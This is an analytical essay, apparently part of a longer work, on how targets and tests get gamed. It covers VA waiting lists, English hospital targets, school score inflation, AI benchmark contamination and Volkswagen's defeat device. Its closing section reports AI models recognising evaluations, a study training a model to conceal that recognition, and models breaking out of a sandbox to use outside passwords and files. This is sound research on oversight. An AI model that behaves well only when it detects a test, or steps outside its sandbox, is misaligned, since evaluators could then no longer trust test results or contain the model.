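The interim report pointed out that the Phoenix leaders had understated new patients' waits in their lists of accomplishments for 2013, which counted toward awards and salary increases. But money may not fully explain why they did so. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), which covers a later investigation with the FBI, reports that measures of access to care made up only about 10% of one senior leader's performance rating in 2012 and 8% in 2013. Other senior staff had similar weightings, and some got favorable reviews even when they missed an access goal.

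Investigators searched more than a million emails and other files and found no evidence in them of intentional misconduct involving the waiting list or the figures. In a recording of a 2012 meeting, a senior leader told supervisors that it was unethical to turn veterans away because no early appointment was available, and asked them to tell her if this happened in Phoenix. Yet the 2014 report had concluded that executives knew their staff were using improper scheduling practices. Both findings may be right, since a manager can know about a practice and fail to stop it without ordering it in writing. Investigators also had less evidence to examine because the hospital had not switched on some of the scheduling software's audit controls.

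Clerks were under pressure even without bonuses. At one VA facility, supervisors received lists of the schedulers whose appointments exceeded 14 days, and schedulers changed the desired dates to keep their names off the lists. They had few honest ways to shorten waits, since they could not hire more doctors. Griffin testified that Phoenix's primary care doctors had more than their target number of patients, counting the patients of doctors who had left.

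The VA had been warned repeatedly. The inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling and waiting times since 2005, and a VA memorandum of April 2010 described many of the same tricks. In May 2013 the VA nevertheless waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the scheduling rules. By August 2014 the inspector general had opened investigations at 93 sites, and the VA had removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. Removing the goal gave staff one less reason to falsify waiting times, but it did not increase the number of appointments available.

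### English waits also fell

REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study of Bevan's research, argues that the health services of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were very similar apart from how governments ran them. Only England combined a few key targets with public star ratings and threats to managers' jobs. At the end of March 2003, England reported virtually no patients waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, while the share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

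False reporting probably explains only a small part of that gap. When auditors spot-checked 41 English trusts in 2002, they found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. If the trusts were about the same size, those three had about 7% of the patients, so they could not have hidden 10% of the total even by hiding every patient on their lists. The auditors may have missed some cases, and they found errors of some kind at 19 trusts, but honest mistakes would not all make waits look shorter.

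Emergency departments also improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they were there, but unless their errors changed between the surveys, some of the improvement was real.

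Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much worse care had become where there were no targets. Nicholas Timmins was more confident. In work on the four UK health systems quoted by LSE, Bevan's university, he wrote that there was "no doubt" the approach had worked in England by making managers concentrate on waits, which fell "sharply and steadily". The comparison of 12-month waits supports him on the longest waits, but it does not show whether hospitals delayed more urgent patients to treat those approaching the limit.

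### Did the four-hour target save lives?

Shorter waits are a proxy for better health, which is what patients mainly want. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) estimated how the four-hour target affected patients' health. The target took full effect in 2004, when hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

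The economists could not compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied to all of them, and there were no systematic records from before it began. They instead used a method called bunching. They sorted 24.7 million visits from April 2011 to March 2013 into ten-minute groups by waiting time and found a large spike just before four hours. They then estimated how long patients would have waited without the deadline by fitting a smooth curve to the data, leaving out waits between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes.

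By this estimate, the target shortened waits in that range by an average of 21 minutes. Patients whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four saved an average of 59 minutes.

To estimate the effect on deaths, the economists had to allow for the fact that the moved patients were different. People who spend longer in an emergency department tend to be sicker, so moving them to before the line raises the death rate there even if faster care does them no good. For example, suppose 600 patients would have left between three and four hours anyway, with a 2% risk of dying within 30 days. The target adds 400 patients who would have left later and whose risk is 4%. If faster care makes no difference, the expected number of deaths is

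600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.04 = 12 + 16 = 28

If only 24 patients die, the deadline has apparently prevented four deaths, or 14% of the expected number. These death counts are invented, but Gruber and colleagues found a 14% reduction in deaths within 30 days among affected patients. By one year the reduction was about 3%. The later journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 21 minutes and 14%.

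The economists also found gaming in the data. Doctors admitted about 12% more patients than expected in the hour before the deadline, but patients did not stay significantly longer in hospital or have significantly more procedures as a result. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to end the recorded wait before the deadline. They contributed to a rise of about 5% in the cost of patients' care over 30 days. If the benefit lasted only one year, the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the range that Britain normally considers good value.

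Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to test whether the extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, had saved lives. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest reductions in waits and deaths, but no larger rise in admissions than other patients. On days when wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but a similar reduction in deaths. Both results suggest that faster care was responsible, although the economists acknowledged on the economics website VoxEU that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a later study of more than 5 million English patients that found a similar pattern, with one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission.

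### Could the lives saved be a statistical illusion?

The spike would not represent faster care if clerks had changed the recorded times. Gruber and colleagues checked for this using the last digit of each waiting time, since accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often. They estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1% of the records. They also noted that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12 and faced fines they could have avoided with a little more falsification. This is good evidence against widespread rewriting of times, but the digit test would not catch a hospital that kept patients in ambulances before starting the clock.

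The estimate would also be too high if doctors had chosen only the healthiest patients to move before the deadline. The economists found that the moved patients did not differ meaningfully from the others in age or in the share who had arrived by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimate too low, if anything. Doctors also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the deadline at any time and about as many doctors on duty.

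A harder problem is that the method assumes the target stopped affecting patients' outcomes soon after the four-hour deadline. Under the target, a hospital gained nothing by hurrying someone who was already late. If staff neglected these late patients, more of them would have died than without the target, and the moved patients would look better off by comparison. The 14% would then partly reflect harm to patients who missed the deadline.

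Even so, there is fairly strong evidence that the target did more good than harm, because doctors and managers generally had to do something real to meet it. They ordered tests sooner and made decisions faster, and even a needless admission got the patient out of the emergency department. In Phoenix, by contrast, a clerk could remove a 101-day wait by typing a different date. The emergency department target fits the case in the earlier employment office model where gaming is hard, and Phoenix fits the case where it is easy.

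Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets. They mainly objected that trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them and that nobody checked it systematically. They suspected that ministers preferred not to audit the data because an audit might have undermined the reported improvements. They recommended independent audits, some uncertainty about how and when officials would measure performance, and random visits, during which an inspector could see the ambulances lined up outside.

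## Preparing for the test: inflated school scores and AI benchmarks seen in training

An exam tests only a small part of what a school teaches. Suppose a language course covers 10,000 words and its exam tests a fair sample of 100. A student who knows 6,000 of the words should score about 60. If her teacher finds out which words are on the exam and drills her on the 40 she doesn't know, she will score 100, although she now knows only 6,040 words. Her score is then no longer a good estimate of how much of the course vocabulary she knows.

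Most preparation is milder than this. A teacher may spend extra time on topics that come up every year, or let the class practice the exam's usual style of question, and some of that teaches the subject too. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect a gain in the skill. The usual way to look for it is to give a fresh test, one that measures the same skill at the same difficulty but that nobody could have prepared for specifically. AI developers have the same problem when a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, and they use the same check.

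### A school district takes an unfamiliar test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States whose schools were under pressure to do well on a commercial multiple-choice test. The district used what the researchers called Test C until 1986, then switched to a similar test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, whose teachers no longer had any reason to prepare them for it.

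The publishers report scores as grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is what a typical student gets in the third month of fourth grade. The national average for third-graders was 3.7 at the time of year the district tested them. The table shows the median school's math score.

| Year | Test | Math score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
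| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The schools scored about four months lower in math on Test C than they had in 1986, even though the district's own figures showed a dip in 1987 followed by a recovery. In 1990 they scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B, after the researchers adjusted for Test C's scale having been set several years earlier. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower. Presumably the teachers had got used to Test B, since the third-graders were different children each year.

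About 750 students took both tests in 1990. In math, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and 16 points lower on Test C.

Children may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a second version of Test B, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official test. Scores were within two percentile points of the official results, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. This also suggests that students had not simply memorized Test B's questions, since they did about as well on new ones. They seem to have been prepared for its format and choice of topics. A new test that imitates the old one too closely won't reveal this kind of inflation.

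The evidence on reading was weaker. The median student did almost as well on Test C as on Test B, but the district's official reading scores had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain to inflate. The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but included some open-ended questions. Students scored 7 percentile points lower on it in reading and 15 lower in math. The researchers had first tried this test in two other districts so that they could allow for its harder question types.

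*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that Koretz and colleagues named neither the district nor the tests, so nobody can repeat their study. The complaint is fair, but they had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as politically risky, and one withdrew weeks before the tests.

National comparisons point the same way. In 1988 J. J. Cannell reported that almost every state and most districts called their students "above average". Three researchers, one of whom later worked on the 1991 study, compared the states' and districts' gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that had no consequences for schools. According to Koretz and colleagues' summary, the national results did not support the gains of the late 1980s, which were partly spurious. This comparison is looser than the one within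 a single district, because a state may teach something well that the national test doesn't cover. Most students can also truly be above average if the publisher calculated that average from a sample tested years earlier.

### Separating a real gain from inflation

Suppose a school's average rises from 60 to 85 on its usual test, but only from 60 to 70 on a fresh test of the same skill.

| | Before | After | Gain |
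|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Fresh test | 60 | 70 | 10 |

Of the 25 points, 10 carried over to the fresh test and 15 did not. The students are better at the subject, but the usual test makes their improvement look two and a half times as large as it is. The calculation gives the same result however the 15 points arose, whether the teacher leaked the questions or set a lot of practice papers.

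An evaluator often has no "before" score on the fresh test and assumes that students would have scored 60 on it. That is reasonable only if the two tests are equally hard. If the fresh test is really 5 points harder, students would have started at 55, so 15 points carried over and 10 did not. If it is 5 points easier, they would have started at 65, and only 5 points carried over. A small mistake about difficulty can change the answer a lot, so much of the effort in a good study goes into ruling it out.

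### Teachers who changed the answers

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for outright cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000. They didn't have the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for erasures and relied on two other signals.

If a teacher corrects students' answers, scores should jump that year and then rise very little or fall the next, because the students have not learned anything that lasts. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated

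(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with a very good teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, and get 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06.

The other signal is in the answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions on many sheets, which leaves identical blocks of answers. A class that misses easy questions but gets hard ones right is also suspicious.

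Large score swings and suspicious answer patterns can each appear by chance, but in honest classes the two are nearly unrelated. Jacob and Levitt measured how often large swings occurred in classes with ordinary answers and used that rate to project how often they should occur in classes with the most suspicious answers. They counted the excess over that projection as cheating. Analysts use much the same reasoning when they look for too many ambulance response times just under eight minutes.

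Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the threshold they used for a suspicious class. They had good reason to describe this as a minimum of 4 to 5%. When they altered real data to imitate a teacher who corrects three answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught only 4% of the cases. With six answers for half the class, it still caught fewer than 60%. When they shuffled students into imaginary classes, they found no cheating, so the method does not seem to produce false alarms by itself.

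Chicago raised the stakes of the tests in 1996, especially for low-achieving students. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others.

NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) describes how Chicago retested 117 classes under close supervision in 2002, which let the researchers check their method. Classes that the method had flagged lost more than a full grade equivalent. Classes with large gains but normal answers did slightly better in reading than before, and randomly chosen classes did slightly worse. A large gain by itself is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and the retest protected good teachers from a false accusation.

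### How benchmark questions get into training data

A benchmark is the AI counterpart of a standardized exam, and contamination occurs when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. A developer can therefore easily contaminate a model by accident, whereas a teacher who changes students' answers does so deliberately.

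The simplest way for a benchmark to get into training data is as a direct copy. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have gone through only the first and largest stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep generating text after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, together with the official solutions, one of which contained the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". Xiaomi's model reproduced 74% of HumanEval, DeepSeek's 9% and Tencent's 7%.

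Such a match is usually strong evidence of a leak, but there are exceptions. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often produce the other without having read it. All four models reproduced about 13 or 14% of the benchmark, and Qin and colleagues sensibly did not count this as a leak.

To remove copies of a benchmark from training data, developers commonly delete any text that shares too many runs of words with it, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. A paraphrase or translation could pass through such a filter because it uses different words. Some developers therefore also compare texts by meaning, but a filter strict enough to catch every paraphrase would probably also delete a lot of ordinary math and code.

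Discussions can give away an answer without repeating the question. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a coding benchmark, describes a task whose hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. That information was in the software's public release notes.

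Finally, a developer can tune a model on problems that resemble the benchmark, or train several versions and keep the one that scores best. Both can inflate the score, but neither is contamination, because the model doesn't have to see any test questions. These practices are the closest equivalent to what the teachers in the 1991 study seem to have done. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one of the models with the most inflated scores showed no strong sign of having memorized the test. They suspected that its developers had trained it with rewards from a system that had learned the correct reasoning steps for the test problems.

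A model may have been trained on test questions published after its stated "knowledge cutoff". *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a Google model on a physics olympiad held in July 2025. The model's cutoff was January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026. As the paper acknowledges, a cutoff usually describes only the first stage of training, and later stages may include newer material.

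### Fresh tests for AI models

The best-known fresh test for AI models is GSM1k, from 2024. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether models were as good at elementary math as they seemed from their scores on GSM8k, a public benchmark from 2021. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from AI, and kept the problems private.

To match the difficulty, they asked for problems with the same number of steps and discarded some so that the answers would be about equally large. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% they would get by guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new test may have been slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have been trained on it, did about equally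 well on both tests.

The most affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Even models with inflated scores could do real math; Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had seen a few of the questions in training, yet showed almost no inflation. Evidence of contamination therefore does not establish inflation, or vice versa.

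Zhang and colleagues thought the leading models did well mainly because they had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had also seen them in training. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test problems from its training data for that model alone. Top models also have less room for a gap, since a model that can solve 95% of the problems without memorization has at most 5 points to gain from memorizing the rest.

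GSM1k is also more like the second version of Test B than like Test C, because its questions closely imitate the original ones. It can show that a model has memorized particular questions, but it is less likely to show that a developer has prepared a model for that style of question.

A 2026 comparison changed the tasks more noticeably. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo had built MaxxBench by altering the requirements or starting code of tasks from an existing coding benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 89 tasks with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The leading models' scores had not dropped this much on GSM1k.

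These drops of 13 and 16 points count as inflation only if the altered tasks are no harder than the originals, and an extra requirement can easily make a task harder. A comparison with programmers who had seen neither version, like Zhang and colleagues' timed trial, would help show whether the altered tasks are harder.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gave other signs of having seen test material. In one task it had to harmonize a tune for four voices, and the hidden tests checked that each voice stayed within a certain range. The instructions gave no ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. By an automatic judge's count, it listed apparent hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some may have been good guesses, since many textbooks give vocal ranges. But guessing alone would explain the difference only if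 the model had become much better at it between versions.

### How many points is a leaked question worth?

Qin and colleagues also recalculated the four base models' scores by marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3.

This is a harsh penalty, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also seen. On GSM8k, ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the questions, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Nobody should conclude that it can solve only 17% of such problems. The questions that it did not reproduce made up 19.9% of the test, and it earned 17.2 points on them:

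17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

On the questions it did reproduce, it earned the other 74 points out of a possible 80.1, or 92%. If the questions it didn't reproduce were equally hard and it had never seen them, memory would have raised its accuracy on the reproduced ones by about 6 percentage points. That is worth about 5 points on the whole test, far less than the 74 that the penalty removes. The effect could well be larger, because a model can learn from a question without later reproducing it word for word. Testing the model on new questions would measure the effect better than either calculation.

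Newly generated questions seem harder for models to recall. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removed parts of questions and had three leading models guess what was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This is evidence about recall, but it does not show how much recall contributed to the models' published scores.

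### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the existing code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and filtered out the faulty ones. It became a standard measure of progress in AI coding.

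In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. Its staff selected the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details of how the code was written. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven had various faults.

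OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It audited only 27.6% of the 500 problems, and chose them because a model had trouble with them. Tests that reject good answers would cause such trouble, so the audited problems were more likely than the rest to be faulty. The 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

Some of the other 362 problems may also be faulty. If o3's training data included the expected function name, o3 could have solved a faulty problem every time, and the audit would have skipped it. Auditing only problems that a model fails also cannot reveal tests that are too easy to pass. The 16.4% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for the whole benchmark.

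OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, including the `edit_only` task, that its staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description. They are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the whole improvement over the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but contamination could easily account for a difference of a few points between two leading models.

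To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 rounds of questions per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, with its line numbers, from little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases of contamination for leaked answers and reviewed its published examples by hand.

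The models may have learned these fixes from the projects themselves, which are public and widely copied, rather than from the benchmark. If so, removing every copy of SWE-bench Verified from the training data would still leave the answers in it.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. The audit supports a narrower claim, that many of the remaining problems are faulty and leading models have seen some of the answers. OpenAI did not compare the models' scores with their scores on equally hard new problems. Contamination raises scores and bad tests lower them, so a model's score could be about right by accident, like the total for enemy losses in Vietnam, and still be useless for ranking it against another model that had seen different answers.

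OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The limits of private tests

An obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation and grammar, has a public ranking but a private test set, and the only questions it releases are samples that are not used for scoring. The paper points out that contamination cannot be undone. According to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a benchmark that no model had seen when it was written may be partly contaminated a few months later.

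A test is hard to keep secret because a model must receive the questions to answer them. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester must send the whole test to that developer. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed companies typically do not train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

A private test can also lose its value without leaking. If a developer who has never seen the questions submits 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that version will have won partly because it happened to suit the questions.

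Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could identify the 82 faulty problems because they could read the descriptions and the tests. If a private benchmark rejected correct answers, a developer would see only a low score and couldn't show that the test was at fault. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Other researchers could then check the problems, though by then the test would no longer be fresh.

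## Behaving differently when tested: diesel cars and AI models

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't hide the fact that it is a test. From the 2009 model year on, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only while the test was running. AI models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use too, and some behave differently when they do.

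### How the cars recognized the laboratory

American regulators measure a car's emissions indoors. The wheels turn on rollers while the car follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and instruments analyze the exhaust. Carmakers know the schedule in advance, so they know what the car's sensors will register during a test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' list of the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Together these "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

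According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in some Volkswagen diesel cars turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. Such software is known as a defeat device and is illegal in the US. Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 vehicles with it. The main excess pollutant was nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. Cars with the 2.0-liter engine emitted up to 40 times the amount allowed, and those with the 3.0-liter engine up to nine times.

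### What the road tests found

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired West Virginia University to measure what European-style diesels emitted on American roads. The university's emissions center proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to its slides (CAFEE, 2019).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle at a state laboratory. The report does not name the cars, but the center's slides do.

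| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | not tested | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The laboratory results varied from run to run by about 0.006 g/km for the Jetta and 0.002 g/km for the Passat, far too little to explain the gap between the laboratory and road results. On a separate drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged 0.26 g/km, six times the limit and 16 times its laboratory result.

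Real driving can be more demanding than a laboratory schedule, and that alone might raise emissions. But the road tests began with a warm engine, while the official cycle includes a cold start, when a car normally pollutes more. That difference should have made emissions lower on the road. The researchers had also checked all three cars for faults and found none.

Even so, the road tests could not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much. The BMW far exceeded the limit on the mountain route, but EPA's case did not involve BMW. A high reading on the road is therefore a reason to investigate a car, but only examining its software can establish that it has a defeat device. Thompson and colleagues limited their claims to the three cars they tested.

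On September 18, 2015, EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB, reports that California sent the company its own letter and that both agencies had opened investigations. A week later, EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

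### Noticing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software was designed both to detect emissions tests and to lower the cars' emissions during them, but an AI model can recognize a test without changing its behavior.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model will misuse a password. The developer gives the model bookkeeping to do for an invented company and leaves the password in an open file. The model may notice that the company's records look fake. Whether or not it writes "this is probably a test" in its reasoning, it may use the password or leave it alone. The test misleads the developer only if the model would have acted differently with a real company's records.

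*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways researchers measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. One is to ask the model whether an interaction was a test. According to the paper, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models answer this question well above chance. But the question itself may introduce the idea of a test, so a correct answer does not prove that the model had noticed the test while it was working.

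Another way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A second AI model searches this text for remarks about being tested. Developers' system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model, usually report how often such remarks appear. This figure is a minimum, because a model can notice that it is being tested without writing it down.

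The third way is to examine the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, with a tool called a linear probe. To build one, a researcher gives the model pairs of prompts, one beginning "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averages the differences in activity between them. This gives a direction from "real user" to "evaluator". The researcher can then calculate how far the model's activity lies along that direction for any new prompt.

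### When the measures disagree

Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two models from the developer Anthropic by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who tracked only these spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

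The mention rate would be an especially bad target, because a developer could lower it without making the model any less aware that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues demonstrated this by training an open model to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning, but to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the trained model mentioned that it was answering a test question in 17% of the cases they judged, but it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers.

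The researchers then used the symbol to check whether probes and two other kinds of internal measurement could detect awareness that the model did not mention. None did consistently better than chance. But the symbol is an imperfect record of awareness. It appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and in 94.3% once the researchers told the model it was being evaluated. When the model isn't told, the symbol seems to track exam-style questions more than tests in general.

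*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from probes in six open models. Given a random test prompt and a random message from a real user, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these results come from the best of each model's many layers, so they overstate how well a typical probe works, and in some models probes at several layers did worse than guessing. Test prompts and users' messages also differ in subject and style, so a probe may detect those differences rather than whether the model is being tested.

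The probes also poorly predicted what the models wrote. The judging model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the correlation between a prompt's probe score and such signs was always below 0.19. In four of the six models, it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction. Models may often notice tests without mentioning them, or the probes may not measure whether models notice.

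### How awareness changes results

Several reports from 2026 describe new models as increasingly aware of being tested, although measures of how common this is differ. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one leading model was safe, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

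Two sets of figures for Anthropic's models show how hard it is to tell whether this matters. The first comes from an audit in which an AI judge used readings of the model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the company's system card. The second set comes from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

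| Model | Awareness shaped a choice | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, misbehavior fell sharply while awareness of being tested rose, which might mean that the newer model behaved well only because it was being tested. But Opus 5.5 had about the same awareness as Mythos 5.1 and went outside the sandbox about a sixth as often, so a model can score well here without being unusually aware. The two columns come from different tests, and Mythos 5.2 may have been particularly good at recognizing the sandbox. cheema complains that the system card hardly addresses this. The 43% figure measures how often awareness influenced a choice, not whether the choice got better or worse.

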